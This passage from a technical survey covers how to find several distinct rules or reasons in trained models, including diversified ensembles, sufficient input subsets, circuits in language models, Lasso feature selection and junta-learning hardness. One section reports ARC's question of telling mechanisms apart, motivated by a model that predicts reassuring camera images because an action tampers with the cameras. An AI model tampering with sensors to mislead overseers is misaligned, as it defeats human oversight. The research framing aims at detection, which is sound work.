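| Dot product | 128 | 79.2% |
| Squared cosine and natural-variation penalty | 8 | 76.2% |
| Same, with fine-tuning | 8 | 84.8% |
| Training with only one informative picture | – | 85.5% |

In the 2021 experiments, the dot product averaged 73.7% with eight networks, compared with 64.2% here, so the outcome depends heavily on the details of training.

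The squared cosine failed because an image has so many pixels. Two networks can both rely on the digit and still have perpendicular gradients if they depend on different pixels of it. Teney and colleagues found that each network used only one or a few pixels.

Their remedy was a second penalty. From unlabelled images, they estimated the directions in which natural images vary, and they penalised the part of each gradient that pointed elsewhere:

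|P∇f(x) − ∇f(x)|²

Here P projects a gradient onto the natural directions. Changing a single pixel is not a natural variation, so a network that responds to isolated pixels incurs a large penalty.

The combination worked well with 4 to 24 networks and stopped working with more. The estimated number of independent directions in these images was also about 24, so for images that estimate is a more useful limit than the number of pixels.

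However, the unlabelled images included collages whose four pictures pointed to different labels, which gave the method examples from outside the agreement region. The reported accuracy also assumes that someone can pick the best network for each test.

The benefit extended to real images. Teney and colleagues trained 12 linear classifiers to detect tumours in tissue images, using features from an existing network. The best ordinary classifier was right 68.4% of the time on images from hospitals absent from the training data. The squared cosine alone raised accuracy to 74.6%, and restricting the gradients to natural directions raised it to 81.6%.

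### Asking for different predictions instead

Another approach trains networks to agree on the labelled examples but give different predictions on unlabelled ones. DivDis, by Lee, Yao and Finn, makes the predictions statistically independent, while D-BAT, by Pagliardini and colleagues, makes them opposite. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that these methods beat gradient penalties by a large margin when the rules agree on all or nearly all of the training data.

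How well D-BAT and DivDis work depends on which unlabelled examples are available. Benoit and colleagues analysed a two-dimensional case in which the first network has learned one of two perpendicular rules. If the two rules disagree on every unlabelled example, D-BAT finds the other rule, while DivDis finds a diagonal mixture of the two. If they disagree on half the examples, DivDis finds the other rule and D-BAT doesn't. On images that pair digits with vehicles, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the unlabelled data moved away from each method's ideal case.

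The choice of network also mattered, as using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining reduced accuracy by up to 20 points on standard tests. Training more than two networks brought no meaningful improvement, which is a serious limit for data with four rules, like the collages. Gradient penalties can run without unlabelled data, but on images they also needed it to work well with only a few networks.

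### Larger networks and named concepts

In 2026, Yunis tested a blocking method closely related to find-another-explanation. It blocks directions in the weights instead of masking input features. The method found the vehicle rule in a small network. On larger networks, Yunis measured how well features learned from one set of photographs transferred to another. An ensemble of ten networks reached 30.4% accuracy when trained with blocking and 29.8% when trained with random restarts. Yunis thinks the blocked networks probably relearned the same features in a different arrangement.

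Penalizing similarity between the networks' internal representations raised accuracy to 35.7%. The penalty compares which examples each network represents similarly, so rearranging the same features doesn't reduce it. But in small language models, the penalty gave no improvement over random restarts. The representations became less similar while the gradients of the prediction loss stayed alike, which suggests that the networks had reduced the penalty without learning to predict differently. These experiments measured performance on new data, so even the successful one doesn't show that each network had learned a separate rule.

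*Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares networks by concepts that people can name, such as a bird's wing pattern or beak shape. Each network first predicts these concepts, then predicts the species from them. Training penalises similarity between the networks' concept predictions while keeping the worst network's loss low. On five image data sets, this produced more varied networks than the alternatives tested, without reducing accuracy.

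The penalty conflicts with another term in the same loss, which trains every network to predict the correct concepts. If all the networks predicted every concept perfectly, their concept predictions would be identical, even if one network identified the bird by its wings and another by its beak. A difference in predicted concepts can therefore come from mistakes about the image as well as from a different rule for naming the bird.

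## Can one trained model have several separate reasons for a decision?

The methods so far look for several rules, usually by training several models. A single trained model can also have more than one reason for the same decision. Suppose a model raises an alarm when A or B is true, and both are true for the current patient. Either one is enough to raise the alarm, so it stops only if we remove both.

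A sufficient subset is a set of an input's features whose values alone are enough to keep the model's decision fixed. It is minimal if no smaller subset of it is sufficient. In this example, {A} and {B} are both minimal sufficient subsets, and they share no features. If the model instead required both A and B, the only sufficient subset would be {A, B}, and removing either feature would stop the alarm.

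These reasons depend on the input. For a patient with A true and B false, the "A or B" model has only one minimal sufficient subset, {A}.

A decision can stay the same when any one feature is removed, even if it has no disjoint reasons. For example, in a majority vote among three features that are all 1, any two features are sufficient for the decision, so removing the third doesn't change it. But any two of these pairs share a feature, so no two reasons are disjoint.

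Whether a subset is sufficient depends on the model, so a Markov boundary of the data may not be a sufficient subset. On the axis-aligned data, for example, {y} is a Markov boundary, but it is not sufficient for a model that computes x > 0.

### Finding disjoint sufficient subsets

To test whether a subset is sufficient, we need to decide what to do with the other features. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, replace each of them with its average value in the data, which is called masking. Let f be the model's confidence in a class and τ the confidence it needs to choose that class. If x_S is the input with every feature outside S masked, then S is sufficient when

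f(x_S) ≥ τ

Their procedure needs only the model's outputs:

1. Mask the features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss leaves the confidence highest, until none remain.
2. Restore the features in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ. The restored features form a sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset permanently, and repeat steps 1 and 2 with the remaining features.
4. Stop when the remaining features together no longer reach τ.

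Suppose a model outputs 1 when a and b are both 1, or when c and d are both 1. Masking a bit sets it to 0. If all four bits start at 1, masking a leaves the output at 1 because c and d are still 1. The next bit to mask must be b, since masking c or d would change the output to 0. Restoring the last two bits masked gives {c, d}, and the next round gives {a, b}. As with XOR, a search that added one bit at a time would have no basis for choosing the first bit.

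Step 1 continues even after the confidence falls below τ, because confidence can rise again as more features are removed. Each subset the procedure returns stops being sufficient if any one feature is removed, but removing several at once may still leave a sufficient subset.

Requiring the subsets to be disjoint keeps the list short but, as with select-and-delete, can cause the procedure to miss a reason. If {a, c} were also sufficient in the example and the first round produced it, the procedure would return one reason instead of two.

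Masking can also make a single rule that combines two features look like two separate rules. Take a model that gives label 1 when x + y is at least 1, and an input with x = 5 and y = 3. If both features average zero, x alone gives a sum of 5 and y alone gives 3, so the procedure returns {x} and {y}. But the model has only one rule, and it depends on both features, since x = 5 is not enough for label 1 if y is −10.

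Carter and colleagues applied the procedure to a network that predicts how reviewers rate a beer's aroma. One enthusiastic review contained three disjoint sets of words, each sufficient for a positive prediction.

They also compared a convolutional network with a plain fully connected network that recognised handwritten digits about equally well. When the convolutional network identified a 4, its sufficient subsets were mostly connected strokes covering a small part of the digit. The fully connected network's sufficient subsets were pixels spread across the whole digit. A subset that was sufficient for one network was typically insufficient for the other, so the networks had different reasons for their decisions despite their similar accuracy.

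### Confident decisions from meaningless pixels

In photographs, sufficient subsets can be tiny and meaningless to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues studied three types of network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. On average, less than 5% of an image, or about 51 of its 1,024 pixels, was enough for 99% confidence. They call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person.

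Four people tried to classify 100 images with only 5% of the pixels left. They were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see the whole image. The networks lost almost no accuracy. The table gives the networks' accuracy on test images, either whole or reduced to 5% of their pixels. "Selected" pixels are the last 5% to remain in step 1 of the procedure.

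| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Whole | Selected pixels | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Whole | Random pixels | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Selected pixels | Selected pixels | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random pixels | Random pixels | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The team found similar behaviour on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The network Inception v3 needed only 9% of an image on average to reach 90% confidence. In a picture of a pizza, the sufficient pixels lay mainly on the outline of the plate and the table behind it, and in a picture of a traffic light they lay in the sky.

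Such small subsets leave room for many disjoint reasons. If each uses 5% of the pixels, up to 20 can fit in one CIFAR-10 image. At 9% each, up to 11 can fit in an ImageNet photograph. A network may have far fewer, but it can have more than one sufficient subset. When Carter and colleagues used a faster search based on gradients on CIFAR-10, it found different sufficient subsets, with more pixels near the edges of the images.

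Different networks also rely on different pixels. One ResNet18 classified images reduced to its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from different starting weights, classified the same reduced images with 25.8% accuracy.

### Are masked images a fair test?

An image with 95% of its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data of a network trained on whole photographs. The network's confidence when it classifies a masked image may therefore reflect how it responds to unfamiliar inputs rather than why it classified the original photograph as it did.

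Two of the results above address this objection. First, networks trained on whole images do no better than guessing when the pixels left visible are chosen at random, so masking alone does not produce the right answer. Second, networks trained only on the selected pixels, and so never shown a whole image, also reach nearly full accuracy. Networks trained on randomly chosen pixels are much less accurate, so the selected pixels seem to carry more information about the class.

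The retraining result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the selection depends on the first network's prediction. If the search tends to keep pixels in different places for cats and trucks, the pixels' positions can reveal the class, and a new network could learn to use the positions and ignore the colours. The retrained ResNet20 is as accurate as the network that selected the pixels, as we would expect if it had learned to recover that network's predictions.

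Another reply is to train the networks on images with missing pixels. When Carter and colleagues removed a random 20% of pixels from every training and test image, the sufficient subsets became larger. They conclude that removing pixels this way reduces overinterpretation. But the larger subsets may also mean that some of the original ones were tiny because the networks had not been trained on images with missing pixels. An image missing 20% of its pixels is also still very different from one missing 95%.

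The values used for masking seem to matter less. In the 2018 experiments, masking with average values changed predictions by roughly the same amount as masking with values drawn from other inputs. Both methods can still produce unrealistic inputs.

### Exact sufficient reasons

Exact methods avoid the choice of a mask by requiring the decision to stay the same for every possible value of the other features. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) set out the definitions in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*. For a classifier κ and an input v with class c, a set S is sufficient if

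κ(x) = c for every input x that has the same values as v on S

A minimal set of this kind is an abductive explanation, or sufficient reason. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the decision when only those features change.

For example, suppose κ gives 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or when x₃ is 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the sufficient reasons are {x₃} and {x₁, x₂}. To change the decision, we have to set x₃ and either x₁ or x₂ to 0. The contrastive explanations are therefore {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}.

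Each contrastive explanation here includes at least one feature from every sufficient reason, because a change that leaves a whole sufficient reason intact cannot alter the decision. A set that contains a member of every set in a collection is called a hitting set. In general, the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, and vice versa. Algorithms use this relation to list both kinds of explanation.

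The relation also limits the number of disjoint reasons. If a decision has k disjoint sufficient reasons, any change that flips it must alter at least one feature in each, and so at least k features in total. If changing a single feature can flip the decision, every sufficient reason contains that feature, so no two reasons are disjoint. But a decision that takes k changes to flip does not always have k disjoint reasons. In the three-way majority vote, flipping a unanimous decision takes two changes, yet any two sufficient reasons share a feature.

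A contrastive explanation shows only that some change to its features changes the decision while the other features stay fixed. Ignatiev and colleagues add a stronger kind of explanation, which specifies a change and the conditions under which it always changes the decision. For the input (1, 0, 0), which has class 0, setting x₃ to 1 gives class 1 whatever the values of the other features. Setting x₂ to 1 guarantees class 1 only if x₁ stays at 1. In their experiments, they found such explanations efficiently for tree ensembles and neural networks on a range of benchmarks.

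Exact sufficiency is much stricter than sufficiency under masking. In the example where x + y must be at least 1, neither x = 5 nor y = 3 is sufficient if the other feature can fall to −10, so the only exact reason is {x, y}, which correctly reflects the mixed rule. In a photograph of a cat, 51 pixels would be sufficient only if no change to the other 973 could change the class. Exact reasons for image classifications are therefore likely to be much larger than masked ones, which leaves less room for disjoint reasons.

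Exact methods, like masking, can consider inputs that would never occur. Some methods therefore allow only inputs that satisfy known constraints or constraints learned from data. As with observational Shapley values, these restrictions can make patterns in the data look like the model's reasons. For example, if we allow only inputs where x and y have the same sign, {y} becomes a sufficient reason for the model x > 0 on the input (5, 3), even though the model doesn't depend on y.

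### Many circuits for one behaviour

We can also look for separate reasons inside a network. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that reproduces a particular behaviour. It is like a sufficient subset made of internal components instead of input features.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly.

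The team then tried to interpret each circuit as a combination of logic gates. XOR can be written as many such combinations, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". On average, the activity of a circuit's units was consistent with 536 interpretations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for units that could represent the steps of each. A match was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding units. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

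Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but this effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

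These figures greatly overstate the number of separate reasons. The team counted every circuit that worked, including those that differ only by a harmless connection. Every circuit in the XOR network also needs at least one of the three connections into the output unit, so at most three of the 85 circuits can be mutually disjoint.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. One is underspecification, where the observations are too limited to determine which explanation is right. The other is overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that are each sufficient, as in the "A or B" model. Restricting the kinds of explanation we accept can reduce underspecification. Overdetermination requires more targeted interventions, such as disabling A and B separately and then together.

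### Nearly disjoint circuits in a language model

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2, an early language model, for different circuits that do the same task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. They first found a set of connections that could do the task alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing those connections.

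The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. The team concludes that the model has many valid mechanisms for the task and that no single component is essential.

However, when the team removed either of these circuits from GPT-2, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly below guessing, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's connections remained. In the "A or B" model, by contrast, removing A leaves B to produce the same decision.

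The few shared connections may explain this. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, but those 11 alone achieved over 90% accuracy. The search also favours circuits whose removal disrupts the task, so it would tend to include any connections that most solutions need.

The team then found three connections that achieved 86.7% accuracy on their own. Removing any one of them from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. This resembles the majority vote, where no feature is essential but the reasons still overlap.

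When Chen and colleagues excluded all three connections, their search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task, but it did find good circuits for each of two sentence patterns separately. The evidence for disjoint reasons is therefore stronger for particular sentence patterns than for the task as a whole.

### Do different circuits compute different things?

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The task was to continue a repeated sequence. After A B C D, some unrelated words and A B C again, the model should produce D. They used words from four frequency ranges, plus a mixture, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

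In the largest model, most of the apparent difference between circuits for rare and common words came from variation between searches. Two circuits for different frequency ranges shared about 37% of their combined connections on average, while two circuits from repeated searches within the same range shared only about 39%.

The circuits also worked in much the same way. Connections found for only one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Replacing a circuit's internal activity with activity from a different frequency range revealed no separate mechanism. The team suggests that several connections can often do the same job, and that small differences in the examples determine which ones the search keeps.

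To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, the team trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, disabling components confirmed that copying and recall used different parts of the network, and the tests detected differences in both structure and function. This makes the result for word frequency more convincing, although the tests could still miss differences inside a single component.

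But circuits for the same task are not always interchangeable. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) analysed GPT-2 on the task of choosing the right name, using 15,840 combinations of analysis settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and their answers agreed little more often than chance. The most common conclusion was that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers, followed by the conclusion that it depends mainly on late layers.

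But many of these circuits may be fragments of a mechanism. A third of them had only ten connections, and about half came from settings that measure the effect of removing a circuit, not what it can do alone. By contrast, the circuits from the four larger Pythia models each recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale's results show that the circuits found can depend heavily on the analysis settings, but the results are weaker evidence that GPT-2 has many complete mechanisms for the task.

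The way we disable a component can also change the conclusion, as can the way we mask inputs. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) set 12 neurons in a small language model to zero, which reduced its preference for the right capital city by 27%. Replacing the neurons' values with values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. Their activity hardly varied between questions, so they probably carried little information about any particular country, and setting them to zero had given them an abnormal value.

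Yavuz also studied questions that require an intermediate answer. In one example about *The Lion King*, the answer is Scar and the intermediate answer is Simba. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from a question whose answer is Simba made the model answer Simba instead of Scar. Yavuz repeated this for other questions, testing all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons each time. Across three models, the full group of neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two disjoint subsets could each change it on their own.

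If replacing either of two disjoint groups of neurons can change the answer from Scar to Simba, any set of neurons that guarantees Scar must include at least one from each group. The original answer therefore depends on several neurons together, and the existence of two such groups doesn't show that the model had two disjoint reasons for it. Such groups appeared in 13 of 15 cases where the model was less confident and 4 of 13 where it was more confident.

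### Can we tell two mechanisms apart?

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), raises a more general problem in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* He asks whether, if a function can give the same output for two very different reasons, there is always a fast way to tell which reason applies to a particular input. He is concerned about a model that predicts what cameras will show after an action. It might predict a reassuring picture because everything is fine, or because the action involves tampering with the cameras.

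His main example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, we choose a random number a below n and divide aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails for some choices of a. But Carmichael numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, pass for every a.

Prime numbers and Carmichael numbers pass the Fermat test for different reasons. A prime passes because it has no smaller prime factors. The Carmichael number 561 passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. The test performs the same kind of calculation on 561 as on the prime 563, so knowing which parts of the calculation were active would not distinguish the two cases.

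Other tests can distinguish them. The Miller–Rabin test also examines smaller powers of a. For n = 561 and a = 2, the remainders are:

- 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves 1
- 2²⁸⁰ leaves 1
- 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67

The square of 67 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If n is prime, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 have squares that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 is not prime. Some choices of a fail to show that a number is composite, but repeating the test with new random choices makes an error extremely unlikely. The AKS test, discovered in 2002, is always correct and takes time polynomial in the number of digits.

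Prime and Carmichael numbers are therefore not an example of two mechanisms that are impossible to distinguish efficiently. Christiano acknowledges this and says he knows of no such example. But a fast test can exist even if we have no way to find it. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found better ones in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into Miller–Rabin automatically.

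The same difficulty could arise if a model's training data contained no Carmichael numbers. "Is prime" and "passes the Fermat test" would then agree on every training example. The model could learn the Fermat test perfectly without learning anything that distinguishes 561 from a prime.

Christiano gives about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "all distinct mechanisms can be distinguished efficiently" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. The question is hard to settle partly because nobody has a precise definition of when two mechanisms are distinct.

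## What goes wrong when features are entangled?

Features are entangled when we can't assign each of them to a single rule. This can happen because features are correlated, so that one carries information about another, or because several rules use the same feature. These are problems even when every feature is meaningful by itself, as blood measurements are. Features can also be entangled because each raw input carries only a fragment of a meaningful quantity, as each pixel does for the position of an object in a photograph. We then need to compute new features from the raw inputs.

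### Why deleting a feature leaves its information behind

Select-and-delete finds separate rules only if deleting a rule's features also removes their information from the data. Correlated features can preserve it. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, give an example with a chain of three features:

X₂ = X₁ + noise, X₃ = X₂ + noise, Y = X₃ + noise

Let X₁ and each noise term be independent and normal with variance 1. Only X₃ affects Y directly. But if we delete X₃, we still have X₂, which accounts for two thirds of the variance of X₃.

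Suppose the label is the sign of Y. The sign of X₃ matches it in 83% of cases, the sign of X₂ in 75% and the sign of X₁ in 67%. Select-and-delete would return these as three disjoint rules of declining accuracy. But X₁ and X₂ predict the label only through their effect on X₃, so the rules are not three distinct explanations.

We can find the substitutes by checking whether each feature still helps once we know the others. Shapley values don't show this because they average a feature's contribution over every order in which we could reveal the features. In the chain, the Shapley values are 11/6 for X₃, 5/6 for X₂ and 2/6 for X₁, even though X₁ and X₂ add nothing once we know X₃. Zheng and Raskutti use the smallest contribution instead of the average, which gives 1, 0 and 0. They proved that this identifies redundant features as long as a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing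 to any larger set. XOR violates this condition because each bit adds nothing until we know the other.

Having the smallest contribution is also a poor reason to discard a feature when two rules both fit perfectly. On the axis-aligned data, x and y both score zero, but discarding both would leave no way to predict the label.

Strong correlation also makes redundancy hard to test. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, only about 2% of the variance of one is independent of the other. In a linear regression, estimating their separate effects then takes about 50 times as many cases as if they were uncorrelated.

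### When does the Lasso find the true features?

Suppose a linear model with a few relevant features generated the outcome, and the data also contain irrelevant features that correlate with them. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the Lasso selects exactly the relevant ones. Take an irrelevant feature and predict it from the q relevant features by least squares, with coefficients a₁, …, a_q. If β₁, …, β_q are the relevant features' true coefficients in the model of the outcome, the condition is

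|a₁·sign(β₁) + … + a_q·sign(β_q)| < 1

and it must hold for every irrelevant feature. Zhao and Yu call this the irrepresentable condition, because it limits how fully the relevant features can represent an irrelevant one.

For a fixed number of features, they proved that if the sum stays below 1 by a fixed amount and the penalty grows at a suitable rate, the Lasso selects the true features with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow. If the sum exceeds 1, no penalty strength gives this guarantee, however much data we collect. An exact copy of a relevant feature also violates the condition, because its sum is exactly 1 in absolute value.

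Zhao and Yu illustrate this with two independent relevant features, x₁ and x₂, and an irrelevant one:

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

Here e is independent noise, and all the variables have variance 1. If the true coefficients are 2 and 3, the sum is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3 and the condition fails. If they are −2 and 3, the sum is −⅔ + ⅔ = 0 and it holds.

The L1 penalty explains the difference. With coefficients 2 and 3, we can give x₃ a small coefficient u and reduce the other two by ⅔u each. The sum of absolute values then changes by u − 4u/3 = −u/3, so the penalty falls in proportion to u. The predictions change only by ⅓ue, which raises the squared error in proportion to u². For small enough u, the penalty falls by more than the error rises, so the Lasso always includes x₃. With coefficients −2 and 3, the same substitution increases the first coefficient's absolute value by as much as it reduces the second's,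 so adding x₃ raises the penalty.

To see how often the condition holds, Zhao and Yu generated 1,000 random correlation matrices for each combination of total and relevant features. The table shows the percentage of matrices that met it when all true coefficients were positive.

| Total features | One eighth relevant | One quarter relevant | One half relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 72.7% | 33.8% |
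| 32 | 83.1% | 22.3% | 1.3% |
| 128 | 43.0% | under 1% | 0% |
| 256 | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |

Real data don't have random correlation matrices, and some common patterns of correlation are harmless. For example, the condition holds if the features can be ordered so that the correlation between two of them shrinks by a constant factor with each step between them. It also holds if every correlation is safely below 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of relevant features. With five relevant features, that limit is only 0.11, and correlations between genes involved in the same process would easily exceed it.

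One remedy is to remove the correlations between features before selecting. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) subtracts from each feature the part that earlier features predict. This restores the condition if every relevant feature comes before the irrelevant ones that correlate with it. If x₁ and x₂ come first in the example, only the noise e remains of x₃. If x₃ comes first, it keeps the information it shares with them, and the Lasso selects it. The method therefore has to start from a roughly correct ranking of the features.

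### Longer lists of solutions

When the first Lasso solution is wrong, a later one on the list may be right. Hara and Maehara tested how far down the list the true features appear. They simulated 100 cases with ten features, two of which determined the outcome apart from noise, and varied the correlation between the features. When the features were nearly independent, the correct pair appeared within the first few solutions. They had to list more solutions as the features became more collinear (closer to linear combinations of one another), and also when they weakened the penalty.

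They knew the correct pair, so they could tell when to stop. They acknowledge that with real data, the list doesn't identify the true solution. Test error helps least when the list is longest, because nearly collinear features give nearly the same predictions on new data from the same source. This example also has only ten features, so we could simply try all 45 pairs.

### Which correlated feature does a model use?

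Correlation also makes it harder to tell which features a trained model relies on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are collinear, no method of ranking them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking reflects the model it describes, a stable one stays the same when the model is retrained, and a complete one orders every pair of features.

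Suppose two features are interchangeable in the data, and retraining with a different random seed changes which one the model relies on more. A faithful and complete ranking must then put the two features in opposite orders for the two models, so it isn't stable.

A single model can assign very different importance to two correlated features. Caraker and colleagues analysed gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. In their idealised version, the feature that the first tree happens to choose gets 1/(1 − r²) times the importance of the other, where r is their correlation. At r = 0.9 that is about five times as much, although the two features are equally informative. They also surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

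Averaging feature importance over many retrained models gives stable scores, with equal scores for equivalent features. But, like an average over a Rashomon set, these scores don't show which feature any one model uses.

### Rules that share features

Rules that share a feature can cause a different problem, even when the features are independent. If one rule uses {a, b} and another uses {a, c}, deleting the first rule's features also destroys the second rule, which needs a. We can allow feature sets to overlap, as Bach's method does, although choosing several balanced sets at once is NP-hard. Here, allowing one shared feature is enough, because the sets still differ in their other feature.

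Both rules in the rotated pair depend on x and y, so even their feature sets are the same. The rules differ in how they weight x and y, which a list of selected features doesn't record.

Feature selection could separate the rotated rules if we first turned the axes by 60 degrees, because each rule would then depend on one of the two new coordinates. But this requires knowing the angle of rotation, which is what we were trying to find.

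No rotation of the axes separates the quadratic pair, 2xy and x² − y². Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes 2xy a difference of squares and x² − y² a product, up to sign. Each function still depends on both coordinates, as it does at every other angle. Only curved coordinates, such as 2xy itself, would separate the two functions.

### How a gap in the data hides the angle

Local independence requires two rules to have perpendicular gradients. Depending on where the data lie, this requirement can determine the angle without any choice of features.

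In the axis-aligned data, label 1 fills the upper right quadrant and label 0 the lower left. Both classes have points arbitrarily close to the origin, so a straight boundary that classifies every point correctly must pass through it. Let φ be the boundary's angle, measured counterclockwise from the x-axis. The boundary avoids the interior of both quadrants when

90° ≤ φ ≤ 180°

Every boundary at an angle from 90° to 180° gives an accurate rule. If a second accurate boundary must be perpendicular to the first, one must be at 90° and the other at 180°. The only pair that fits is therefore the y-axis and the x-axis.

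Next, leave an empty angle δ, smaller than 45°, along each side of both quadrants. The boundary now has more room:

90° − δ ≤ φ ≤ 180° + δ

If the first boundary is at 90° + t, its perpendicular partner is at 180° + t. Both are in the permitted range whenever

−δ ≤ t ≤ δ

A family of pairs 2δ wide therefore classifies every training example correctly. The two rules in each pair are

x·cos t + y·sin t > 0 and −x·sin t + y·cos t > 0

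The gradient penalty is zero for every pair in the family. With a gap of 15°, the rule x > 0 could become roughly 0.97x + 0.26y > 0. The original and tilted rules disagree on a twelfth of all directions, none of which contain training data.

More data from the same source would not close the gap, unlike the small gaps that any finite sample leaves, which shrink as points are added. If the data fill the quadrants, 100 points spread evenly by angle leave an average of about 0.9° empty beside each edge, and 1,000 points leave about 0.09°.

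Choosing the pair with the widest margins on both sides would select one pair from the family, but not necessarily the right one. When the gaps are equal, this method selects the two axes. If the gap is 20° beside the y-axis and 10° beside the x-axis, it selects a pair tilted 5° from the axes, so the result depends on which cases happen to be missing from the data.

Feature selection avoids this ambiguity because x > 0 and y > 0 is the only pair of rules in the family that uses disjoint features. It returns that pair whatever the size of the gap. But it would return the same pair, still with a perfect score, if the true rules were tilted by 5°. Disjointness is a stronger assumption than local independence, and it can't be tested with these data.

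Labelled examples inside the gaps would narrow the family. If δ is 15° and we find an example with label 1 only 5° above the x-axis, the range of possible tilts shrinks from 30° to 20°.

### Finding a few relevant features among many

Even when the data determine the answer, finding it may take too long. A k-junta is a function of n bits that depends on only k of them. We can learn one by trying every set of k features, which takes about nᵏ steps. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (Chandrasekaran and Klivans, 2025) reports that the best algorithms for independent, evenly distributed bits reduced this to about n^(0.7k) and then to about n^(0.6k). For ten relevant features among 1,000, the number of steps falls from roughly 10³⁰ to 10¹⁸, ignoring constant factors.

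Parity is a particularly difficult case. Its label shows whether the number of ones among the k relevant bits is odd, so XOR is parity with k = 2. When the bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a set of bits that omits even one relevant bit doesn't help predict the label.

If the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination solves the problem quickly. Each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and the method solves these equations by adding them together. Noise ruins this method because each addition combines the equations' errors. If each label is wrong 10% of the time, a sum of 20 equations is wrong about 49% of the time, which is almost no better than guessing. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that every known algorithm for noisy parity needs a number of steps whose exponent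 grows in proportion to k.

Bshouty and Haddad (2024), in *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning*, showed that an efficient way to approximate how many features a noisy parity uses would also give an efficient way to learn parities. A search for disjoint rules can therefore fail to determine even the size of the feature set to look for.

There is firmer evidence that learning is hard when the inputs can be correlated in any way. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn juntas (functions that depend on only k of their n inputs) in general, even when k grows more slowly than the logarithm of n. The proof assumes that learning with errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography, is hard to solve.

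Vardi's proof uses encrypted messages as training data. Each message encrypts one bit, which is the label. The features are large tables of numbers computed from the message, and the secret key determines which few entries are enough to recover the bit. An algorithm that learned to predict the label could therefore break the encryption. The features are heavily entangled because they all come from the same message. It is not known whether juntas are equally hard to learn from independent, evenly distributed bits.

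These results concern the worst case, and small changes can remove the difficulty. Suppose x₂ is 1 in 55% of cases instead of exactly half. The label x₁ XOR x₂ is then 1 in 55% of cases with x₁ = 0 and 45% of those with x₁ = 1, a difference that shows x₁ matters. For independent features, slight random shifts of this kind make every relevant feature detectable by itself with high probability.

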